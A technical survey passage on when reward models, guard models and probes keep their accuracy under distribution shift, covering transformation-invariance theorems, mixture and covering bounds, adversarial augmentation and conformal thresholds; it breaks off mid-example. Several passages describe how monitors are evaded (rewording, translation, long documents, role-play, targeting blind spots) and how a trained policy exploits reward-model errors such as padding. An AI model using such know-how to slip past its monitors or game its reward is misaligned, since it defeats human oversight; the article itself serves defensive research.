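# Coverage guarantees for learned evaluators under distribution shift

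## Learned evaluators, distribution shift and three meanings of coverage

Learned evaluators are trained models that score or classify the inputs and outputs of other models. Language model developers mainly use two kinds, reward models and monitors. A reward model gives a response a score that approximates human preference, and developers use the score to train another model or to choose among its answers. A monitor runs alongside a deployed system and flags unsafe inputs or outputs. Some monitors, called guard models, are themselves language models. Others are probes, small classifiers that take the monitored model's internal activations as input.

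An evaluator learns from a finite set of labelled examples and is then applied to inputs that differ from them, a mismatch called distribution shift. The shift can be an accident of where the data came from, or it can arise because a person or a training process has searched for inputs that the evaluator gets wrong. Developers try to prepare for both by widening the training data, either through data augmentation, which adds transformed or generated examples, or by collecting deliberately varied ones. Evidence on how much this helps comes from theorems, controlled experiments and reports from deployed systems.

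### Scores, rankings and flags

Most reward models learn from pairs. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives the usual training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that human choices reflect those strengths with some noise. Write r_c for the score of the chosen response and r_r for the score of the rejected one. The predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is

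P = σ(r_c − r_r), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the loss on the pair is −log P.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a robustness test for reward models, uses a pair of answers to a prompt asking for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better answer names a dolphin and a shark, while the worse one lists three animals. Suppose a reward model gives the better answer a score of 2 and the worse one a score of 1. The difference is 1, so P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss over the whole dataset, with the largest corrections where the ranking is wrong.

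The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as scores of 2 and 1. A score therefore has no natural zero, and a high score does not by itself mean that a response is acceptable. For this reason, researchers usually measure a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. The loss also constrains scores only on the pairs in the dataset. For a response unlike any in those pairs, the score depends on whatever pattern the network happened to learn.

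A monitor also needs a threshold. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, score 2,160 safe conversations of a familiar kind and choose the threshold that only 1% of them (about 22) exceed, so the false positive rate on those conversations is 1%. They then measure recall, the share of unsafe conversations that score above the same threshold. A low false positive rate matters because there is so much safe traffic. At 1%, a million safe conversations produce 10,000 false alarms. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on validation data, with false alarms weighted most heavily.

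Whatever method developers use to choose the threshold, its error rates apply to the conversations they used to choose it. One guard model that Feng and colleagues trained caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations resembling its training data, but 0.0% of conversations in which an assistant wrote insecure code. It caught 0.6% of those in which an assistant invented a software tool or hid that a tool call had failed. Tool calls in the training data always succeeded and carried the label "safe", and the guard model had apparently learned that tool calls are safe.

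### Five ways the inputs can change

Michel's thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), sorts distribution shifts by which part of the data changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, for example to new topics, languages or formats, but the correct label for each input does not. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model that ranked English summaries with 72.3% accuracy and translated the material into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell to 64.4% on average. It fell by about 2 points when only the prompts were translated and by nearly 7 when only the responses were, so the effect also depends on which part of the input shifts. Kramár and colleagues trained the Gemini probes, which are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks,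 on short prompts. Users also send very long ones, so the troublesome covariate shift was in length.

A change in the mix of known groups is a milder case, since the training data contains every group and only the proportions change. It lowers overall accuracy when the evaluator is less accurate on a group that grows. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 1,843 preference pairs into African American Language using translation rules that speakers had checked. All 17 reward models tested ranked the rewritten pairs less accurately, by 4 points on average, and the paper suggests unrepresentative preference data as one cause. If an evaluator is 80% accurate on mainstream English and 76% on the dialect, raising the dialect's share of traffic from 5% to 50% lowers overall accuracy only from 79.8% to 78%, which a developer who tracks the average could easily miss. It can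 also be hard to decide what counts as a group. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that every reward model it tested preferred one dialect on some topics and the other dialect on others, so a developer who balanced the data by dialect alone could still leave gaps.

Concept shift means that the correct label for the same input changes. In Michel's example from toxicity detection, some slurs and historically charged words are insults from one speaker and ordinary in-group speech from another. If annotators assumed that the speaker was an outsider, a monitor that is trained on their labels and reads only the text will be wrong about insiders, however many such sentences it trains on. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Coverage guarantees mostly assume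 that it doesn't occur.

Selection by a policy, the model whose outputs the reward model helps to train or select, has a different origin. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which developers fit the reward model to a fixed set of preferences and then train the policy to produce responses that score highly. The responses drift away from the ones that annotators compared and towards high scores, including undeserved ones. If annotators happened to prefer longer answers, for instance, the policy can raise its score by padding. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one response in a thousand. It looks nearly perfect on a random sample, but if a developer draws 1,000 responses and keeps the top scorer, there is a 63% chance that the pool contains at least one overrated response. Developers usually limit the drift by penalising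 the policy for moving away from its starting point. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, from the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that a reward model's faults come from errors in the human labels and errors in how the model generalises from them. More varied data of the same quality can help only with the generalisation errors.

Deliberate attacks also cause distribution shift. Someone who wants a monitor to pass a dangerous request can reword it, translate it, bury it in a long document or wrap it in a role-play, and try again after each failure. The attacker picks inputs because the evaluator gets them wrong, and training a policy against the evaluator favors inputs for the same reason. Both cases are called adversarial shift. They differ from ordinary covariate shift because retraining the evaluator changes which inputs it gets wrong, and so which inputs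 it will face. An attack may still resemble covariate shift, since the request is just as dangerous after rewording.

### Measuring the distance between training and use

Two quantities appear throughout the theory. The density ratio is how many times likelier an input is in use than in training. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, on a scale from 0 to 1. A made-up evaluator with three kinds of input illustrates both:

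| Kind of input | Share in training | Share in use | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Code | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Medical questions | 1% | 10% | 10 |

The two columns differ most on the event "not chat", which has a probability of 10% in training and 40% in use, so the total variation distance is 0.30.

Suppose the evaluator is right about all chat and code but wrong about every medical question. It is 99% accurate on inputs from the same distribution as its training data, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure that it fails on an entire group. Its accuracy is 90% in use, and zero if an attacker sends only medical questions.

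As long as the correct labels stay the same, each quantity gives an upper bound on the error in use. This error is at most the largest density ratio times the error on the training distribution, here 10 × 1% = 10%, which equals the actual error. It is also at most the error on the training distribution plus the total variation distance, here 31%, which is valid but much too pessimistic. According to Michel's thesis, bounds from total variation are generally vacuous in practice.

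Total variation distance and the density ratio can also differ sharply for the same shift. If 1% of inputs in use are of a kind absent from training, and the other proportions barely change, the total variation distance is only 0.01 but the density ratio for those inputs is infinite. Average error can rise by at most one percentage point, yet the evaluator may be wrong on every new input, and those may be the inputs that matter for a monitor.

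### Coverage in three senses

Researchers use "coverage" for several different guarantees, and readers can easily mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about another.

Distributional coverage is a property of the data. Song and colleagues say that a dataset covers a policy if, for every prompt and response, the policy is at most C times as likely to produce the response as the process that generated the data, where C is a constant. This caps the density ratio, so an evaluator with low average error on the training distribution has at most C times that error on the policy's outputs. If the training error is 1%, a C of 5 limits the error on the policy's outputs to 5%, which might be tolerable, but a C of 200 guarantees nothing because the limit exceeds 100%. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" in a related sense, to mean the probability that a language model puts on high-quality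 responses.

Transformation coverage is a property of an evaluator and a stated list of transformations. Each transformation, such as a paraphrase, changes an input without changing its correct label or ranking. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, seek a predictor h whose error Pr[h(T(x)) ≠ y] is low for every transformation T on the list. Data augmentation has the same aim, and they prove that training on transformed copies achieves it in some settings.

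The guarantee is weaker against an attacker who adapts to each input, because Montasser and colleagues assume that the attacker commits to a transformation before seeing the inputs. If each of 20 paraphrasing styles fools a monitor on a different 5% of requests, an attacker who must settle on one style succeeds 5% of the time, while one who can choose a style for each request always succeeds.

Conformal coverage comes from calibration, a step after training in which developers use fresh labelled examples to set a threshold. The evaluator then outputs a set of plausible labels, which is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) explains that the proof makes no assumption about the shape of the data or the quality of the model. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration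 examples together with the new input would leave their joint probability unchanged. Distribution shift generally breaks that condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the guarantee marginal because it holds on average over calibration sets and new inputs, not necessarily for any particular group. The guarantee can also be uninformative, since a monitor that always outputs both "safe" and "unsafe" always includes the correct label but never distinguishes safe inputs from unsafe ones.

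An evaluator can have one kind of coverage without the others. For example, a monitor might receive traffic that is 95% English and 5% Swahili, and be right on all the English and wrong on all the Swahili. If its training data had the same mix, the density ratio is 1 everywhere and distributional coverage is perfect. A 90% conformal guarantee can also hold, because it allows misses on 10% of inputs and only 5% are in Swahili. But the monitor has no transformation coverage for translation, so a user who translates every request into Swahili raises its error rate from 5% to 100%.

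Now suppose the developers remove Swahili from the training data but keep it in the calibration data. The monitor loses distributional coverage because the density ratio for Swahili is now infinite. The conformal guarantee still holds because it depends on the match between calibration and use. Or suppose the developers add translated examples until the monitor handles conversations in both languages, and its users then switch to writing software. The monitor still has transformation coverage for translated conversations, but it loses distributional coverage and the conformal guarantee because neither the training data nor the calibration data contained any code.

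In work on selective prediction, where an evaluator may decline to answer, coverage has another meaning. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) defines it as the share of cases that a language-model judge decides without abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the word both for that share and for the conformal guarantee. "Answer rate" is a clearer name for the share. In one experiment in the 2026 paper, with a tolerated error rate of 20%, a judge accepted its own first verdict on about 45% of trivia questions and passed the rest to a web search. A higher answer rate would make the judge more useful, but it is not evidence that it can handle unfamiliar questions.

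All of these guarantees depend on where the inputs come from. When ordinary users supply them, a developer can sample the traffic, estimate how far it has shifted from the training data and collect more of whatever is missing. When a policy in training supplies them, they move further from the evaluator's training data the harder developers optimise the policy. An attacker can target the 1% of inputs on which the evaluator always fails. AISI's *Learning Theory* similarly argues that safety arguments based on average behaviour give little assurance if someone can force the system into rare, unsafe states. We therefore need to ask both which unseen inputs developers can cover with training data and who chooses those inputs.

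## Theorems about training on transformed and diverse data

If developers can list how inputs might change, they can train and test an evaluator on every item on the list. Montasser and colleagues work out how much labelled data this takes and what it guarantees. Other theorems don't need a list, but some of them assume that inputs in deployment are a mixture of the kinds in the training data, and others assume that every new input is close to a labelled one.

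### The worst transformation on a list

Take a list of k transformations and a class H of predictors, meaning everything that the training procedure could output. For a predictor h and a transformation T, write err(h, T) for the share of mistakes that h makes after T has changed every input. Montasser and colleagues judge a predictor by its largest error over the list, and compare it with

OPT = min over h in H of ( max over T of err(h, T) ),

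the worst-case error of the best predictor in the class. Their learning rule follows the same formula, with error rates measured on a sample. Apply each transformation to each labelled example, measure every predictor's error rate on each transformed copy of the sample, and choose the predictor whose highest error rate is lowest.

Suppose monitor A errs on 1% of plain requests, 1% of French translations and 10% of requests wrapped in a role-play, while monitor B errs on 4%, 5% and 6%. A has the lower average error rate, 4% against 5%, but the rule chooses B because its worst error rate is 6%, against 10% for A. The guarantee is relative to OPT, so it can still be weak. If every monitor in the class errs on at least 30% of role-plays, so will the chosen one.

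How much data the rule needs depends on how flexible the class of predictors is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. Cut-offs on a single score have VC dimension 1 because a cut-off can flag or pass any one input, but it can't flag the lower-scoring of two inputs and pass the higher-scoring one.

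Let V be the VC dimension of the class of all functions that first apply a transformation from the list and then a predictor from H. Montasser and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, (V + ln(1/δ)) / ε² examples are enough for the chosen predictor's worst-case error to be at most OPT + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the proof, that many examples ensure that every predictor's measured error under every transformation is within ε of its true error. The best predictor's measured worst-case error is therefore at most OPT + ε. The rule picks the predictor with the lowest measured worst-case error, so the chosen predictor's measured worst case is also at most OPT + ε, and its true worst case is at most OPT + 2ε. Using ε/2 in place of ε throughout gives OPT + ε.

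V is often little larger than the VC dimension of H alone. A finite list of k transformations adds at most a term proportional to log k. Linear transformations add nothing, even if there are infinitely many, as long as each predictor begins by multiplying the input by a matrix W that training can set freely. Transforming the input by a matrix A first is the same as replacing W with WA, which gives a predictor that is already in H.

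Rotating or masking an image is linear, and so is replacing every word of a text with a fixed substitute if each word has its own coordinate. A language model's table of word vectors can absorb that substitution in the same way. A paraphrase that depends on context is not linear. Montasser and colleagues also list convolutional networks and transformers among the classes their result covers. This seems too broad, because those networks reuse the same first-layer weights at every position and cannot in general absorb a map that moves content between positions. If a neural network does the paraphrasing, the composed class consists of deeper networks, and the known bound on V grows roughly with their depth times their number of parameters.

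In the worst case, transformations can make learning much harder. Montasser and colleagues prove this with a construction in which H has VC dimension 1 but V is at least n, for any n. Take 3n inputs. Each subset P of n inputs has its own transformation, which moves all 3n inputs to new locations, and its own predictor, which outputs "unsafe" only at the new locations of the inputs in P. The training data comes from the 2n inputs outside one of these subsets, which is hidden from the learner, and all 2n are safe. The predictor for the hidden subset makes no mistakes under any transformation, whereas the others flag some safe inputs. After n examples, a learner still has to guess which of the remaining inputs belong to the hidden subset, and its expected worst-case error is at least 25%.

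This lower bound applies to proper learners, which must output a predictor from H. An improper learner may output any predictor, and in this construction it could always answer "safe" and be right. Montasser and colleagues leave open how much improper learners can improve on the bound in general. The same gap between proper and improper learners exists when attackers choose a change for each input. For that setting, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) uses an improper learner that combines predictors trained on resampled data.

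### Long lists are cheap to test

Bounds based on the VC dimension V are too loose for estimating how much data a large neural network needs. If V is a billion, an ε of 0.01 requires roughly 10^13 examples. Developers can instead train an evaluator however they like and then test it on fresh examples, and the number of test examples they need doesn't depend on the size of the network.

Suppose they apply one transformation to n labelled examples and measure the error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this rate is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With k transformations, the probability that at least one of the k measured rates is off by more than t is at most k times as large (the union bound). Setting 2k·e^(−2nt²) equal to 5% and solving for t gives a margin that holds for the whole list at once with 95% confidence:

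t = √( ln(40k) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 test examples, the margins are:

| Transformations on the list | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points |
| 28 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points |

reWordBench has 28 transformations. Applying them in sequences of up to four gives 637,420 combinations, so a developer could test every sequence and still have a margin below 3 points. Each transformed example keeps its original label, so the developer would need no new labels, but the evaluator would have to run about 6.4 billion times. If the k distributions were unrelated, the developer would need a separate labelled sample from each, and labelling costs would grow in proportion to k.

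The developer must fix both the evaluator and the list before looking at the test examples. The margin also applies only to what is on the list, so an evaluator could pass all 637,420 sequences and still fail on requests in Morse code.

Montasser and colleagues point to a theorem by Yann Brenier, which implies that for numerical inputs, under mild conditions, some map turns the training distribution into any given target distribution. A list of all maps would therefore cover every such shift, but it would be useless for learning because it includes the map that turns every input into the same sentence. After that map, no predictor can separate safe inputs from unsafe ones, and OPT is at least the share of the rarer label. Developers have to leave some maps out, so the guarantee depends on how well they choose which to include.

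### When training on every copy is enough

Ordinary data augmentation is simpler than the min-max rule. Developers put all the transformed copies into one dataset and minimise the average error. Montasser and colleagues prove that this is enough when OPT is zero, meaning that some predictor in H makes no mistakes under any transformation. The average error is zero only if every error is zero, so a predictor that fits the enlarged dataset perfectly also minimises the maximum error. Training also needs fewer examples in this case, about (V·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε. At an ε of 1%, dividing by ε rather than ε² reduces the number of examples by a factor of about 20, after accounting for the extra logarithm.

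When OPT is above zero, the model with the lowest average error can still have a high error on one transformation. In the example of the two monitors, plain training on all copies would select A despite its 10% error on role-plays. OPT is nearly always above zero for preference data, because annotators disagree and no reward model can match all of their choices.

Montasser and colleagues give a procedure for this case that repeats ordinary training. It starts with equal weights on all transformations and trains a predictor on transformed copies of the data, drawn according to the weights. It then raises the weights of the transformations on which that predictor did badly, trains another, and so on. The final evaluator picks one of the trained predictors at random for each new input. The proof requires 8·ln(k)/ε² rounds for k transformations. With 28 transformations and an ε of 0.05, that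 is about 10,700 training runs, which is too expensive for large models. Adjusting the weights during a single run would avoid this expense, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

The procedure also needs a finite list of transformations. Montasser and colleagues give the example of an input at 5 on the number line, labelled "negative", and transformations that add 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The procedure can train on any finite set of these shifts and may still return a cut-off just beyond the largest one, so that every larger shift gets the wrong label. A monitor trained on prompts of up to 10,000 words could fail in the same way at 20,000.

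### When nobody knows which transformations matter

Adding a transformation on which every predictor does poorly can make the min-max rule choose a bad predictor. In another example from Montasser and colleagues, one predictor errs on 1%, 1% and 49% of inputs under three transformations, and another errs on 49% under all three. Both have a worst-case error of 49%, so the rule may return either.

Their alternative is to choose the predictor that achieves a measured error of at most ε on as many transformations as possible. Suppose some predictor in H has a true error of at most 1% on k transformations. With ε set to 3%, and enough data, the chosen predictor has a true error of at most 9% on at least k transformations. Developers can also give each transformation a weight, such as its expected frequency in use, and maximise the total weight instead of the number. This suits ordinary traffic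 but is risky against an attacker, because the rule leaves error high on the transformations where low error is hard to achieve, and the attacker can use exactly those.

A third objective subtracts from the error under each transformation the lowest error that any predictor in H achieves under that transformation. This prevents a heavily garbled version of the text, on which every monitor is close to guessing, from dominating the comparison. The objective requires a sample size of the same order as the min-max rule.

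### Transformations that change the label

All of these results assume that a transformation does not change the correct label. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) examine this assumption in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, using a model in which every input combines features that determine the label with features that vary between environments. They prove that a predictor generalises to all environments if it is optimal on the training environments and stays optimal under every transformation that preserves the label-determining features. The proof also assumes that each training environment provides unlimited data and that the training environments together contain every value of the label-determining features.

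Vuong and colleagues argue that developers can rarely meet this condition when they have few training environments. To identify safe transformations, developers need to know what the label depends on, and that often requires knowledge of the setting where the model will run. Changing the colours in a photograph usually doesn't change its label, but it does change the meaning of a traffic light. In text, replacing names with placeholders leaves a request for malware just as dangerous, but it can turn harassment of a real person into harmless fiction.

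Such mistakes also affect the test in the previous example. Suppose a transformation changes the correct label of 5% of inputs but the developers keep the old labels. An evaluator with a measured error of 2% could then have a true error of up to 7%, plus the statistical margin, and more test data would not reveal the extra error. The mistakes also harm training, because they teach the evaluator to ignore a feature that affects the correct label. Aggressive transformations cover more of the inputs that the evaluator will meet in use but are also more likely to change labels, so developers would benefit from having people relabel a random sample of the transformed examples.

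### Mixtures of training distributions

Developers often have data from several sources and don't know in what proportions the same kinds of input will turn up in use. For mixtures, the guarantee takes one line to prove. Let an evaluator have error rates e₁, …, e_n on n training distributions, and let the inputs in use come from the i-th distribution with probability w_i. The error in use is

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_n·e_n ≤ max(e₁, …, e_n),

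because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. If a monitor errs on 1% of chat, 3% of code and 4% of medical questions, its error on any blend of the three is at most 4%. The bound holds even if an attacker sets the proportions, provided that the attacker cannot choose individual inputs.

If the inputs in use are at total variation distance d from the nearest mixture, the error can again rise by at most d, because d bounds the change in the probability of any event, including a wrong verdict. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) prove this step for binary classifiers in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*. If 5% of the monitor's traffic is legal questions, which were absent from training, then d is at most 0.05 and the total error is at most 9%.

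Zhang and colleagues give an example of how pessimistic this bound can be. Inputs lie on a line from −1 to 1, and the correct label changes at 0. In training, 10% of inputs are below 0, and in use 90% are. The total variation distance is 0.8, but a classifier that switches at 0 makes no errors on either distribution. If it switches at 0.01 instead, its error rates on the two distributions differ by 0.8 points, while the bound allows a difference of 80.

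Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, use a less demanding measure, which counts only differences that a classifier from a given class could detect. Developers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell two datasets apart. The bound on the error for an unseen distribution then has four parts:

- a weighted average of the errors on the training distributions
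- the distance from the unseen distribution to the nearest mixture
- the largest distance between any two training distributions
- a term for disagreement about the correct labels.

Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that a dataset's diversity matters as well as its size, because more varied sources make it more likely that an unseen distribution lies in or near the set of their mixtures. They suggest this is also why augmentation often helps.

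They draw a more doubtful conclusion from the distance between training distributions. They reduce this distance by training a network to represent all the sources alike. When labels are consistent and the unseen distribution is a mixture, the one-line proof shows that the distance term is unnecessary. Vuong and colleagues explain that reducing it can also do harm if the sources contain different shares of each label. Suppose half of a monitor's red-teaming data is unsafe but only 1% of its ordinary traffic is. If the network makes the two sources indistinguishable, the monitor must flag the same share p of each. Its error rates are then at least |50% − p| on one and |p − 1%| on the other, which add up to at least 49 percentage points. In Vuong and colleagues' comparison on five image benchmarks, two methods that align sources averaged 62.6% and 62.0% accuracy, against 63.3% for plain training.

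Mixing data sources also does not create new combinations of their features. Training on English code and Swahili chat, for example, does not cover Swahili code. Vuong and colleagues therefore call data "sufficiently diverse" only if it includes every combination of label-determining and incidental features, which means 10,000 combinations for 20 languages, 50 topics and 10 formats. Transformations can help, since a reliable translator turns English code questions into Swahili ones without new labels.

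The distance term remains in the general bounds even when developers augment the training data. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, bound the error in use by the sum of the error on augmented data, the total variation distance between the original training distribution and the distribution in use, and a model complexity term. Their proof divides the space of network parameters into cells. If augmentation covers a wider neighbourhood around each example, the cells are larger and fewer, so the complexity term shrinks. The distance term stays the same, so at a distance of 0.3 the bound is at least 30% regardless of the amount of augmentation.

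The proof also requires augmentation to give every small change to an example some probability. Yoo and Yoon checked this on images and found that AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, produced many samples close to the originals, while StyleAug, which changes the artistic style, produced almost none. In their tests, augmentations that covered the area close to the originals tended to improve robustness more consistently across kinds of shift. This is reasonable evidence for including small changes, but the theorem gives no similar reason to expect success on inputs far from the training data.

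### Covering the input space

Developers who have neither a list of transformations nor clear groups may still be able to measure how far apart two inputs are. For text, they usually measure the distance between embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent passages. They can then try to place a labelled example near every possible input.

Let f(x) be the evaluator's score for an input x, and g(x) the correct score. Assume that both are L-Lipschitz, meaning that the score changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Let r be the covering radius, the largest distance from any input to its nearest labelled example, and let e be the evaluator's largest error on the labelled examples. If s is the labelled example nearest to x, then

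|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| + |f(s) − g(s)| + |g(s) − g(x)| ≤ Lr + e + Lr = e + 2Lr.

With L = 1, r = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the error is at most 0.25 on every input, including any an attacker picks. The derivation does not depend on how often an input occurs.

No training method can do much better under the same assumption. If an input is at least r from every labelled example, two L-Lipschitz functions can agree on all the labelled examples and still differ by 2Lr at that input. Either function could be the true one, so any evaluator trained on those examples is off by at least Lr there in one of the two cases.

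The number of examples needed is a problem because it grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. Suppose inputs are points in a cube with sides of length 1, and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate. Each labelled point then covers a smaller cube with sides of length 2r. If r = 0.1, covering the whole cube takes 5 points per side, or 5^d points in d dimensions. That is about 10 million points in 10 dimensions and about 10^14 in 20, and text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions or more. Real inputs fill only a small part of the cube, which reduces the number needed, but an attacker can choose inputs outside that part.

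The same growth appears in proofs about robustness to small perturbations. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) covers the perturbations around a single input with (1 + 1/γ)^d points, where d is the dimension and γ is the slack in the comparison between the learner and the best predictor. In 20 dimensions, that is about a million points for γ = 1 and about 10^14 for γ = 0.25.

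A cover needs fewer examples if it leaves out part of the distribution. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) proves a bound for covers that reach only a share p of the inputs. In terms of the Lipschitz bound, if scores run from 0 to 1, the average error is at most p(e + 2Lr) + (1 − p). Leaving out the most unusual 2% of inputs adds at most 0.02 to the average error and may make the radius much smaller. But there is no guarantee for that 2%, and an attacker could target it.

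Developers who can label only a fixed number of inputs can choose them by farthest-point selection. They start with any input, then repeatedly label the one farthest from its nearest labelled example. The k-centre problem is to choose k examples that minimise the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any input to its nearest labelled example. Farthest-point selection gives a radius at most twice the smallest possible, as long as the distance obeys the triangle inequality. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this idea to choose training images. They bound the gap between the average loss on all the images and on the labelled ones by a multiple of the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the total number of images grows. A new label tightens this bound only if it reduces the radius.

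Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, finds an unstated condition in this argument. At least for common loss functions, the proof requires deterministic labels as well as a model that fits its training labels perfectly. If two labels are equally likely for every input, a model that is trained on a single label and predicts it everywhere has no training error. Neither the model nor the label probabilities vary with the input, so the bound approaches zero, while the actual error is about 50%. Annotators who split evenly over pairs of responses would produce such data, so the theorem does not apply to typical preference datasets without changes.

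Equilbey also measures how small the radius would have to be. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. Even after a correction that removes an unnecessary factor from the original bound, the bound is informative only when the radius is below Δ. At that radius, every input has the same label as its nearest labelled example, so a developer could copy the labels across. On a set of 2,000 handwritten digits, farthest-point selection had to label between 88% and 93% of the images to bring the radius below Δ, depending on which of eight distances Equilbey used. On a second, simpler set of digits, it had to label 54%.

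Farthest-point selection was not reliably better than choosing images at random. It uses labels on isolated, unusual images, which can leave most of the data farther from any labelled example. Minimising the average distance instead of the largest one gave more accurate classifiers than random choice on both sets of digits, under every distance tested. These experiments were small, with at most 148 labels, but they suggest that an evaluator for ordinary users should cover typical inputs well. The maximum distance still matters when someone may attack the evaluator, because an attacker would look for the isolated inputs.

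The covering bound is useless if the embedding places answers that deserve very different scores close together. For example, "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" might be only 0.02 apart, while one deserves a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. L must then be at least 50, and at a radius of 0.1 the bound allows an error of 10, even though the maximum score is 1. Conversely, if the embedding places a request far from its translation, farthest-point selection will choose both for labeling, which wastes a label.

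### Generating new examples

Worst-case augmentation creates new inputs rather than choosing among existing ones, as farthest-point selection does. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) aim for a model that performs well on every distribution within some distance of the training data. They measure distance by how far inputs would have to move in the network's last hidden layer, because they expect this layer to reflect meaning better than raw pixels do.

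Their method alternates between two phases. In the first, it changes a training image step by step to raise the model's loss minus a penalty for moving too far in the hidden layer. The altered image keeps its old label and joins the dataset. In the second, the model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle can start again from the altered images. A low penalty produces images farther from the originals. Since nobody knows in advance how far the inputs in use will be from the training data, Volpi and colleagues also train several models with different penalties and use the most confident model for each new image.

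Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits and tested on four other sets. Accuracy rose on three that looked quite different from the training data, including photographs of house numbers, but fell on the most similar one. They attribute the fall to a trade-off between accuracy on distant and nearby distributions. Preparing for a severe shift could therefore reduce accuracy for a developer who expects only a mild one.

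The procedure does not check whether an altered image's label is still correct. The penalty discourages large movements in the hidden layer, but that layer is part of the model being trained, so the model's mistakes about meaning also affect the measured distance. Text is a further difficulty because a word cannot be changed by a small step in the direction of higher loss. Developers have to either alter embeddings, which may not correspond to any actual sentence, or search over rewrites.

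Later methods vary what the search looks for. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) notes that the distance penalty can keep new examples too close to the originals, so it also pushes them away. *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2021) perturbs the network's internal features in directions that increase the model's uncertainty, which requires no knowledge of which changes are plausible. Maximum-entropy augmentation similarly rewards examples on which the model spreads its probability over many labels. AugMax draws ordinary image operations at random and searches for the blend that raises the loss most. Because it uses only these operations, the original label is more likely to remain correct.

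Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) turn the worst-case objective into a test for a finished model in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*. They compute the highest average loss that any distribution within a given distance of the training data could cause, again measuring distance in the model's internal representation. One unit is the distance to the nearest distribution on which the model gets everything wrong, so a worst-case guarantee at 1.2 units must allow for an accuracy of zero. On the altered images they tested at that distance, a model trained with Albuquerque and colleagues' method was between 75% and 90% accurate. The guarantee was valid but far below the measured accuracy, and distance alone could not explain the 15-point spread.

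Worst-case search may also find the same flaw repeatedly. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping a varied collection of examples. Developers choose features that should vary, such as the kind of harm and the style of the request, and arrange them in a grid. A program rewrites existing prompts, assigns each new prompt to a cell, and keeps it only if it fools the monitor more thoroughly than the prompt already there. With ten kinds of harm and ten styles, developers get up to 100 distinct attacks to label and train on.

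A full grid means that the search reached every cell, but it doesn't measure the error rate in any of them. To measure it, developers can treat the cells as components of a mixture and test each separately. Measuring the error in all 100 cells to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,660 labelled examples per cell, or 166,000 in total. These examples must be random draws from the cell, because the search is designed to collect unrepresentative ones. If the 100 cells were 100 label-preserving transformations of the same requests, one set of 1,660 labelled examples would be enough for all of them.

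## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

Developers can use fresh labelled examples to measure a finished evaluator's error rate, or to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit. Split conformal prediction chooses such a threshold. It works with any evaluator, because the proof of its guarantee uses only the order of the scores. The proof no longer holds when the inputs shift, and each repair needs its own assumption.

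### From ranks to a threshold

Suppose a monitor gives every conversation a danger score, and its developers have 199 unsafe conversations that they did not use in training. They set the threshold at the 10th smallest of the 199 scores, and the monitor flags every conversation that scores at or above it.

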